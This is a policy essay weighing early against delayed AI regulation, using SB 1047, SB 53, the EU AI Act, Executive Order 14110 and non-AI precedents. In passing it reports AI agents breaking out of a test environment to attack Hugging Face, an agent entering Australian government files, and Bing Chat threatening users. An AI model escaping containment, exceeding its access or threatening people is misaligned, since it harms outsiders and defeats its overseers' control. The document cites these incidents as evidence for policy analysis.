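Officials know from the incidents of summer 2026 that AI agents can break out of a test environment and attack outsiders. They know much less about how a system far more capable than people would behave. A detailed rule on isolating agents during tests is therefore more likely to fit the actual risk than a detailed rule on superintelligence. A government doesn't have to write both at the same time.

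### Reasons to wait

Economists have studied a similar problem in irreversible decisions. In a 1974 paper, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land. If later information might show that the land was worth more untouched, developing it now gives up the chance to use that information. Developing it now can then be a mistake even if the expected benefits exceed the costs.

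Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business in their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*. In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year, which currently sells for $200. Next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $773, because the company avoids the loss it would take if it built now and the price fell.

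A law that legislators can't easily repeal resembles that factory. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in *How I Approach AI Policy* that every law fixes the assumptions of particular people at a particular time, and that these assumptions often turn out to be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. He also expects the vast majority of today's statutes to remain on the books in 2030. His example is SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill that applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Ball says this compute threshold was out of date before the governor vetoed the bill.

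A rule that misses its target can also make later rules harder to pass, because legislators who voted for an embarrassing law may not want to vote for its replacement. A bill that fails to become law seems to do less damage to later efforts. California, for example, passed SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047.

Ball supported the successor, though he had opposed SB 1047 because he wasn't confident enough about when or how models would become dangerous. He had publicly promised to reconsider if models learned to reflect on their work, catch their mistakes and backtrack, and he concluded that OpenAI's o1 could do this. His approach is more defensible than just asking for more evidence, because he said beforehand what evidence would change his mind. His reversal also shows how quickly the case for waiting can weaken, since a single product release persuaded him.

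Winter and Bullock describe the libertarian writer Adam Thierer as arguing that governments should enforce existing laws, help companies set voluntary standards and otherwise let people innovate without permission. They have some sympathy for this view, since they think excessive regulation of nuclear power may have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by keeping dirtier fuels in use. But they point out that almost nobody would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market. They also think detailed rules on nuclear weapons would probably have been foolish before anyone had begun developing the weapons. Whether to write detailed rules for AI therefore depends largely on how far its development has gone.

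### Which step is irreversible?

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours delaying whichever step people can't undo, which isn't necessarily passing a law. In their example, that step was developing the land. Releasing a powerful open model is a closer match than passing a statute, because a legislature can repeal a statute but nobody can recall the model. A government that waits while companies take irreversible steps also loses options.

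A reader made a similar objection to Ball's essay. Ball predicts that AI politics will become coarser and more populist as the effects of AI grow. If he is right, governments may not learn which law would be wise until it is impossible to pass.

Both sides can therefore appeal to path dependence, the way early choices limit later ones. Ball sees it as a reason to wait, while *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that early choices should be taken seriously because a technology's early design can be as hard to change as an early law. It cites the foundation of the internet as a precedent.

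### Reasons to write early

A government that knows what a rule will require can start building the institution to apply it. Suppose a draft rule requires inspectors to check how a developer isolates its agents before each large training run. An agency can then estimate how many inspectors it needs and what they must know. Without the draft, it can only hire generally capable people.

Lobbying is another reason not to wait. As companies grow, they can spend more on lobbying, and more of their customers stand to lose from new rules. Lobbying is already intense. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite a report that Mark Zuckerberg told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

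Ramzanali and Lenhart use "regulatory debt" to describe what happens when a government relies on laws written for other purposes instead of passing suitable ones. Their main example is privacy. In 1973 a US government committee proposed a code for computerised records that would have banned secret databases and given people the right to see and correct their own records. Congress turned the code into law in 1974, but only for federal agencies. It then passed narrow laws for particular industries, sometimes after a scandal. For example, it passed a law protecting video rental histories in 1988 because a reporter had obtained a Supreme Court nominee's.

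This history is weak evidence that lobbying defeats late rules, because Ramzanali and Lenhart attribute much of it to a general turn against regulation in Washington. But it shows that a government can wait decades without getting a better law. The code itself became the foundation of data protection laws elsewhere in the world.

A further reason comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major policy changes become possible when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. These opportunities are brief, so people who already have a proposal have an advantage. A serious AI accident would probably create such an opportunity, and legislators would have little time to write a bill from scratch.

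Some companies will have their own draft rules ready. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Critics thought it set such a high bar for blocking a dangerous model that the government might never block one. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill. If nobody else has a complete draft when an accident happens, a company's draft could become the starting point for legislation.

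Officials may also act without any new law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. A government that declines to write rules in advance may therefore end up improvising them. Improvised rules are easy to reverse but give companies and the public little idea of what to expect.

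Finally, writing out the details helps people find problems they would miss in a slogan. Almost anyone could support a law against "systemic risk" from AI, but the EU's AI Act has to define the term, and its definition covers effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". Because the definition was written down, Kolt and colleagues could object that it largely ignores failures that spread unpredictably from one connected system to another.

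### How likely does the harm have to be?

A simple example shows how these arguments compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule that fits the technology is worth 100, a misfit is worth −20 and an irreversible disaster is worth −200. A rule written now has a 40 percent chance of fitting. If the government waits two years, it will know enough to write one that always fits. Let *h* be the chance of a disaster during those two years, and assume that any rule, even a misfit, would prevent it. The expected values are:

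- acting now: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−20) = 28
- waiting: 100 × (1 − *h*) − 200 × *h* = 100 − 300*h*

Acting now is better when *h* is above 24 percent. The table shows how this threshold moves when one assumption changes. The fourth row combines the two changes above it.

| Assumption | Chance of disaster above which acting now is better |
|---|---|
| Original example | 24% |
| Legislators can revise a misfit so that it is worth 60 | 8% |
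| A misfit doesn't prevent the disaster | 37.5% |
| Legislators can revise a misfit, but it doesn't prevent the disaster | 17% |
| A misfit discredits later rules, so it is worth −60 | 32% |
| Lobbyists have a 30% chance of blocking the later rule, which leaves a value of 0 | 16% |
| The later rule has only a 70% chance of fitting | 14% |

In every row, someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent should wait, and someone who puts it at 40 percent should act now. Between those figures, the answer depends on questions about politics as well as AI. Being able to revise a misfit rule makes the largest difference, cutting the original threshold by two-thirds. Ball's argument for waiting therefore depends heavily on his belief that legislators rarely fix their mistakes.

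It also matters how well a poorly designed rule works before it is corrected. A reporting rule with a poorly chosen threshold may still alert officials to a dangerous model, but a rule that requires safety tests for the wrong ability may do nothing to prevent a disaster and could even falsely reassure people.

The example assumes that the later rule always works if no disaster has happened yet, which makes waiting look safer than it is. A well-informed response can come too late, as with the border closures in Kolt and colleagues' pandemic comparison. For example, an official might not understand how a dangerous model works until thousands of people have copied it.

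The threshold also depends on how bad the disaster would be. In the original example, if the disaster is valued at −1,000 instead of −200, acting now is better once the chance exceeds about 6.5 percent.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

People in the California debate also disagreed about how much evidence a government should have before it acts. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that a government should have strong evidence of a risk before it adopts "highly committal policy" to address it. They feared that major legislation might do more harm than good if lawmakers didn't understand the risk. They also pointed out that existing compute thresholds had no solid evidence behind them.

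Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that requiring a high standard of evidence leads policymakers to systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and can choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of that record.

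Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because such rules produce the missing information.

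They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registering advanced models, assessing their risks, documenting how to shut them down and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute.

This distinction answers part of Ball's complaint about thresholds. A bad threshold in a registration rule makes some companies fill in unnecessary forms, but the same threshold in a rule on releasing models may keep a harmless model off the market or let a dangerous one through.

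Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. They place a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047. The wording is strikingly similar, but the evidence differed. By 1965 doctors had extensive data linking smoking to lung cancer, whereas the letter concerned mass casualties that no AI model had caused. Casper and colleagues also found that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* didn't disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to examine the article's argument closely, but they don't refute it.

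Process rules may also be more burdensome than Casper and colleagues suggest. One of their goals would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. They expect this to make developers take more care, which costs more than paperwork, so a company could reasonably regard such a rule as a serious commitment.

Still, the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers and officials to write a blueprint matching conditions, such as a model capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. They thought people could agree on a response even if they disagreed about how likely the condition was. This amounts to drafting rules before the evidence arrives. Casper and colleagues criticised the plan as too vague because nobody could tell when its milestones had been met, but they didn't criticise it for starting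 too early.

The remaining disagreement is about transparency. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more of it, but also further study of which companies to cover and what to ask them. Casper and colleagues would require disclosure first and improve the rules later. The incidents of 2026 support the second approach. Australia's government waited months to learn that an AI agent had got into its files, and more research on the ideal reporting threshold would not have shortened that wait.

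### Drafting, publishing, enacting and enforcing

A government can draft, publish, enact and enforce a rule at different times, and most arguments about whether to "regulate now" apply to only some of these stages.

| Stage | Reason to wait | Reason to start early |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The work may go out of date | A crisis favours whoever has a draft |
| Publishing | A weak proposal may discredit later ones | Critics can find the flaws |
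| Enacting | Lock-in makes errors last | Agencies take years to build, and lobbying may grow |
| Enforcing | A misfit imposes most of its costs | Companies may ignore a rule without penalties |

The case for waiting is weakest at the drafting stage. A draft doesn't bind anyone, takes little more than staff time, and can shorten the delay before a law. Suppose that in the original example the chance of disaster during the two-year wait is 30 percent, spread evenly over both years. Enacting a law now is worth 28 and waiting is worth 10. If the government needs one year to gather evidence and another to write and negotiate a bill, it could do both at the same time in the first year. The chance of disaster before the law takes effect would then fall to 15 percent, and the expected value would rise to 55. Drafting early is therefore better than either enacting a law now or waiting to start, although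 real negotiations may not go so smoothly.

Drafters can test their rules on invented incidents. SB 53's drafters might have noticed the gap in their definition of a critical incident if they had imagined something like the Hugging Face attack.

Publishing a draft lets outsiders do the same, but opponents can attack an unfinished proposal, and supporters may become too attached to it to accept changes. A government can reduce these political risks by publishing several alternatives, described as options. Secrecy has risks too. The leak of Anthropic's draft probably caused more suspicion than an open consultation would have.

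Lock-in matters most when a law is enacted, but it affects some parts of the law more than others. The statute that creates an agency has to come early because hiring takes years. Numbers such as compute thresholds go out of date faster, so legislators could leave them to the agency or have them expire. They could also enact a rule that takes effect only if a specified event occurs.

A gap between enactment and enforcement gives companies time to prepare and legislators time to correct mistakes, but it also leaves people less protected in the meantime. A law that takes effect in three years does little to prevent a disaster in the first year, so the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to enforce rules early as well as pass them early.

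### Stating directions instead of rules

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) offers an alternative to full proposals. It assumes that AI far more capable than people may arrive this century, and examines how this should change what people already want from government. The paper calls this approach a vector field, a mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Here each point is a political position, and the arrow shows which way someone who holds it should move.

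In their notation, someone who now gives an objective the emphasis *X* should give it the emphasis *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*) in the circumstances *Y* that superintelligence would create. Suppose one party wants to spend 2 percent of the AI research budget on safety and another wants 10 percent. If *f*<sub>*Y*</sub> doubles the figure, they should move to 4 and 20 percent. The parties still disagree about the amount, but both should want an increase.

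Bostrom and colleagues recommend moving towards, for example, more work on AI safety and laws that can adapt quickly. They want everyone to receive some of the benefits of superintelligence, because everyone would be exposed to its risks. They also want to prevent the mistreatment of any digital minds that can suffer.

A general policy direction can last longer than a detailed rule. A compute threshold may be obsolete within a year, but "make the rules easy to revise" will probably still be good advice. People with different values and politics can also accept the same direction. Agreement is harder when people disagree about the future, because these directions are based on the assumption that superintelligence is coming. Someone who expects AI to change society gradually may see no reason to follow them.

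Directions can also obscure the most important choices. Bostrom and colleagues want governments either to be able to decide and act quickly or to slow AI development enough for ordinary decision-making to keep up. A president who seeks emergency powers and a campaigner who wants a slowdown could both claim to be following that advice. Bostrom and colleagues also say that avoiding catastrophe might require intensive global surveillance, which many of the people they hope to persuade would reject.

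*Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a LessWrong post, questions why anyone should list policy aims now, especially when the list is incomplete. One answer is that drafters can use the list to check their work, for instance by asking whether officials could amend a licensing law within weeks. Bostrom and colleagues intend the list as criteria for judging concrete proposals, which they leave to further research. Someone still has to write those proposals, because general aims are not specific enough for companies to comply with or courts to enforce.

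## How have detailed early rules fared?

Governments have written several detailed rules for AI without knowing how it would develop. Two older laws, on home music recording and embryo research, have been in force long enough to show how such rules fare over time.

### The EU AI Act

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted AI by use. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes four levels of risk from "specific uses of AI": unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Software that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, for example, and a spam filter minimal-risk. The drafters assumed that each system would have a purpose its maker could state in advance.

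The proposal was meant to accommodate changes in the technology. The European Parliament summarised it as offering a "single future-proof definition of AI", and the Commission would have been able to update an attached list of AI techniques without new legislation. But this flexibility didn't help classify large language models. The same model can write software, summarise a novel and rank job applicants, so it doesn't belong in any one of the four risk levels.

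Officials noticed this problem a year before ChatGPT. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a draft that national governments discussed that November, said general-purpose systems had no intended purpose and so shouldn't trigger any of the Act's requirements. In late 2022 the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk rules to them, but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says this followed an intense push by large technology companies. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, gave a simpler explanation in Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023): the Council had thought it too early to regulate such models.

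ChatGPT's popularity ended the delay. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the Parliament's draft of June 2023 as the first to take full account of general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI was still among twelve unsettled topics that the Council of the EU (2023) listed for the last round of talks, and negotiators agreed on it in December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, but is otherwise mostly organised by use.

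That chapter imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model could pose such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that people already saw this number as outdated and that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local companies. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but having that power doesn't ensure that it will use it. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

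Companies were supposed to show that they met the high-risk duties mainly by following technical standards that had yet to be written. In May 2023, the Commission asked European standards bodies to write them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Some countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

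The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. It also softened the duty to train staff. Companies originally had to ensure that employees understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support their learning.

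Changing the law was slow and had drawbacks. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had gambled on a delay ended up better off than those that had prepared on time, which had spent money earlier than necessary. The postponement also gives companies more time to sell exempt systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally stays exempt unless its design changes significantly.

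The new dates are fixed, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. But if the remaining standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as the one on social scoring | Apply since February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
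| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | Applies since August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | Apply since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed to August 2028 |

The bans were the first part of the Act to apply, and the EU has added to them instead of delaying them. One likely reason is that a ban doesn't depend on a standards body finishing its work. The newest bans still require some technical judgement. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, explains that the maker of a general image tool can break the law by failing to install adequate safeguards, and regulators will have to decide what is adequate as the tools change.

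### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. These thresholds rested on the assumption that the most dangerous models would be among the most expensive. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

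Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models at the time. Winter and Bullock note that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million, and conclude that the bill's cost threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months.

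DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company said this left out its earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the additional training that turned the base model into R1, so a new company could not have built R1 from scratch for $6 million. But SB 1047 counted only the computing cost of training, at market prices, so the figure is roughly the right one to compare with the bill's threshold.

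The model fell below the computation thresholds too. It used 37 billion of its weights for each token, or piece of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

That is about one-thirtieth of California's threshold and one-third of the EU's. The EU threshold may therefore be both too low, because it covers a growing number of models, and too high, because it would have missed this one. Raising it, as France and Germany wanted, would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

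Calling the threshold "obsolete" is too strong if the aim was to regulate the companies at the frontier, whose largest models continued to cost far more than DeepSeek's. It would have been a reasonable way to learn about new dangers early, because it would have covered the first developers to reach a dangerous ability. But it would have been a poor way to contain those dangers, because it would have missed developers that copied the ability cheaply some months later.

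Starting in 2027, a state agency could have revised SB 1047's computation threshold, but only the legislature could have removed the $100 million cost threshold. After the governor vetoed the bill, California took a year to pass a successor, SB 53.

| Provision of SB 1047 | What happened to it in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Kept |
| Threshold of $100 million in training costs | Dropped, though the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
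| Published safety plans and incident reports | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept, but for fewer people |
| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Dropped |

SB 53 wouldn't have covered DeepSeek's model either, because the legislature removed the number that had embarrassed the first bill's supporters but kept the computation threshold, which has the same weakness. Audits have since started to return through Illinois's SB 315 and California's new process for validating auditors.

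### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. No publicly known general-purpose model had used that much computation, so the order was aimed at the next generation. Its drafters assumed that computation was a fair guide to danger. They relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for mobilising industry in emergencies, to require these reports.

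President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Nothing had shown that the threshold was wrong. According to Winter and Bullock, the affected AI companies hadn't objected to reporting in principle, though some conservatives objected to the use of the Defense Production Act.

The commerce secretary could have changed the thresholds without going to Congress, which made the executive order easy to keep current, but a new president could also revoke it with a signature. A statute would have been harder both to update and to repeal. In this case the politics changed before the technology did, but an official choosing between an order and a statute has to guess which will change first.

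Some of the order's work outlasted it. The government's AI testing centre, announced the same week as the order, still exists under another name, and California law now includes the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

### The proposed moratorium on state laws

A promise not to regulate can also be a detailed early rule. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most AI-specific laws. Supporters feared that companies would face fifty conflicting sets of rules. They assumed that Congress would write national rules, or that the country could do without AI-specific rules until 2035.

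The Senate removed the moratorium before anyone could test those assumptions. If it had passed, it would almost certainly have blocked SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law. This might have made less difference in the summer of 2026 than it seems, because SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack anyway. The moratorium would have done more harm by preventing states from closing that gap.

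Repealing the moratorium would have required Congress to pass another law, and companies that had planned around ten years without state rules would have lobbied against it. Of the AI rules discussed here, the moratorium would have depended most on a single view of the future. A two-year ban would have addressed some of the same concerns about conflicting rules and given Congress a deadline. Anthropic's leaked draft bill shows that interest in overriding state laws has continued since the moratorium failed.

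### Tape recorders and embryos

In the late 1980s, record companies feared digital audio tape because it could make perfect copies of music. Congress assumed that people would make those copies on machines built for the purpose, and the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 covered digital recorders but left out ordinary computers. The Act required the recorders to block copies of copies. It also charged their makers 2 percent of each recorder's price, with a similar fee on blank tapes, to compensate musicians and record companies.

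Few households bought the recorders, and people copied music on computers instead. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, because it took its music from a computer's hard drive. Winter and Bullock use the Act as an example of how badly governments predict technology, but bad prediction may be only part of the explanation. The Rio's maker told the court that leaving out computers was a negotiated compromise to keep the computer industry from fighting the bill. Congress could have extended the Act to computers later, but it would have had to overcome the industry's opposition first. The rules on recorders are still law, though there is very little left for them to regulate.

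Britain's limit on embryo research has lasted much better. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should need a licence to study human embryos and should not keep one alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about 15 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and from then on an embryo can't normally split into twins. The committee relied on this fact and on a judgement that people who disagreed about when life begins might still accept a clear limit.

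In 1985 a bill to ban research on human embryos won an early vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, but ran out of time. Scientists and doctors ran a voluntary licensing scheme until 1990, when Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which made the 14-day limit law and created a regulator.

That Act's definition of an embryo soon went out of date because it referred to fertilisation, and cloning can produce an embryo without fertilisation. Judges had to decide whether the law covered cloned embryos, and in 2008 Parliament rewrote the definition but kept the limit unchanged.

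Changing the 14-day limit would also take an Act of Parliament, but for decades scientists had little reason to ask for one because nobody had come close to keeping an embryo alive that long. In 2016, two teams reached 12 or 13 days. Once the limit began to restrict research, pressure to change it grew, and in 2024 the regulator recommended doubling it to 28 days.

### Why did one last and the other fail?

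The most useful difference for AI policy is what each rule refers to. The 14-day limit refers to the development of human embryos, which is the same whatever equipment a laboratory owns. The tape rules refer to particular machines, and people can copy music on many other kinds. Computation thresholds have the same weakness, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The EU's ban on making intimate images of people without their consent is more like the 14-day limit, since the victim suffers the same harm whichever system made the picture. Drafters can check for this weakness by asking whether a rule would still make sense if engineers achieved the same result in another way.

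Other differences between the two cases could also explain the outcomes. When Parliament adopted the 14-day limit, scientists were far from being able to reach it, whereas AI companies passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations within a few years. Britain also had a specialist regulator that could judge each research project, and six years of public argument before the law passed. A government that expects transformative AI within five years doesn't have time for a debate that long. With only two cases that differ in all these ways, nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

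A rule can also last because it is hard to change, even if it isn't good. Some scientists think the 14-day limit now prevents research that could help explain miscarriages. Someone who agrees might call the limit a success for its first 26 years and a case of lock-in since.

### Wrong predictions and political defeats

People on both sides of the debate about early rules cite failed laws, but the laws failed for different reasons.

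| Rule | Did a prediction fail? | Did opponents defeat it? | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, about fixed purposes and the speed of standards | No, though governments delayed parts of it | The original bans |
| SB 1047 | Partly, about the cost of capable models | Yes, by veto | Computation threshold, safety plans, incident reports |
| Executive Order 14110 | Nobody had shown that it did | Yes, by revocation | Computation threshold in state law, testing centre |
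| State-law moratorium | Nobody could test it | Yes, in the Senate | Nothing so far |
| Audio Home Recording Act | Yes, about how people would copy music | Partly, if industry pressure kept computers out | Rules with little to regulate |
| 14-day limit | Only about how to define an embryo | No, though a ban came close | The limit and the licensing system |

DeepSeek's low training cost can't have caused SB 1047's veto, which came four months earlier. Supporters of waiting can fairly cite the cost threshold in SB 1047 as an example of how quickly numbers go out of date, but the bill's defeat isn't evidence that early rules fail in practice, because nobody ever had to follow it. The same is true of the moratorium.

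The AI Act's gap on general-purpose AI is also weaker evidence for waiting than it seems. Officials had seen the problem by 2021, but the Council put off the hard questions because it thought the time wasn't right, so waiting was part of the mistake. Because the Act was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared, legislators could add a chapter on general-purpose AI before it became law.

These six cases can't show how often early rules fail, because they aren't a random sample. Winter and Bullock picked the tape law to illustrate bad prediction, and a supporter of early rules would naturally pick the embryo limit. Embarrassing failures also attract more attention than successes. Even if five of six randomly chosen laws had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 percent to more than 99 percent.

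The provisions that survived in the American AI rules mostly produce information, and include safety plans, incident reports and a centre that tests models. Their survival fits the argument that governments should start with such measures, but it doesn't show that the measures work. Companies may have tolerated them because they are cheap, and legislators may have dropped the ban on dangerous releases because it was the provision most likely to stop a company from doing what it wanted.

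## Can rules be written to change as AI changes?

Legislators who expect a rule's numbers or definitions to go out of date can make the rule depend on a condition, leave its definitions to an agency, apply it to companies of a certain size instead of to particular models, or give it an expiry date. Each of these options postpones a hard decision or hands it to someone else, and can fail when that decision has to be made.

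### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment states in advance what a developer must do if its AI gains a certain ability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) gives an example about chemical and biological weapons. The commitment applies if a model's advice could give someone with a college education but no relevant expertise more than about a 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, using perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer must then make sure that determined users can't get this advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model's weights. If the developer can't do both, it is not allowed to release the model or even keep it.

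People who disagree about when, or whether, AI will gain a particular ability can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the ability next year expects strong safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects developers to run some tests and do little else.

Agreeing on the tests is harder. The ideal experiment would compare how many weapons novices built with and without the model, but nobody could run it safely. Most developers instead use quick tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably can't help a novice build a weapon, but one that passes may still be far from being able to. Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show that a model is getting close to that ability, which leaves a safety margin but causes more false alarms.

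Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, also warns that these commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first company framework that matched safeguards to an AI model's abilities. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. In 2024, Karnofsky thought that within about two years governments might be able to base regulations on commitments that companies had tested. So far, the California and New York laws that require companies to publish their frameworks don't specify which safeguards a particular ability requires.

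### Definitions set by an agency

Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the law should both set rules and create institutions that can produce them. Winter and Bullock, reasoning similarly, would have an agency define "frontier model" because an agency can change a definition much faster than a legislature can pass a new law.

Early versions of SB 1047 came close to having rules that could change as AI changes. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the $100 million cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill wouldn't cover them. Start-ups wouldn't have had the same reassurance if an agency could change the definition, so a more flexible bill might have had more opponents.

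An agency can update only the parts of a law that it controls. The EU's AI Office has wide discretion over which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, but it cannot change the fact that the AI Act regulates models instead of the companies that make them. As a result, Winter and Bullock note, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own full set of duties.

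American courts limit how much power Congress can give an agency. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a standard the Supreme Court set in 1928 and kept in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The test is lenient, and the Court hasn't struck down a law for failing it since 1935. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) is a more serious obstacle. It requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political significance, and a licensing system for frontier AI would probably raise such a question. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, though it accepted that Congress can expressly ask an agency to define a term.

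An agency that stretches an old law to cover AI is therefore likely to lose in court. A new law that tells the agency to define "frontier model", and lists what it should consider, has a much better chance of surviving. Conditional laws have an even longer history. In 1813 the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on British trade that depended on a presidential finding about how Britain and France treated American shipping. A law is likely to be upheld if Congress chooses the consequence and an official only decides whether the condition has been met.

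Delegation also makes definitions easier to weaken for political reasons. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, a new president can more easily replace the people who set a definition, and the new appointees could use the same flexibility to weaken it. Under California's SB 53, the state's technology department will recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. This gives up the speed that delegation should provide.

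### Thresholds based on a company's size

SB 53 uses a company's revenue as a threshold. Accountants already measure revenue, and it doesn't fall when engineers find a cheaper way to train a model. A rule that applies to companies can also cover everything they do, including internal tests like the ones in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

A revenue threshold can miss the developer of a dangerous model, because a new laboratory could raise billions of dollars and train a powerful model before it had anything to sell. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so it can miss a company that is growing quickly. A threshold based on research spending would catch the new laboratory, but companies can more easily dispute what counts as research than what counts as revenue.

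SB 53's main duties apply only to companies that exceed both a revenue threshold and a computation threshold, so the law exempts any company that falls below either one. If exceeding one were enough, the law would have fewer gaps but would cover more harmless companies. Neither approach helps much with an open model that thousands of people have modified, because there may be no large company left to regulate.

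### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

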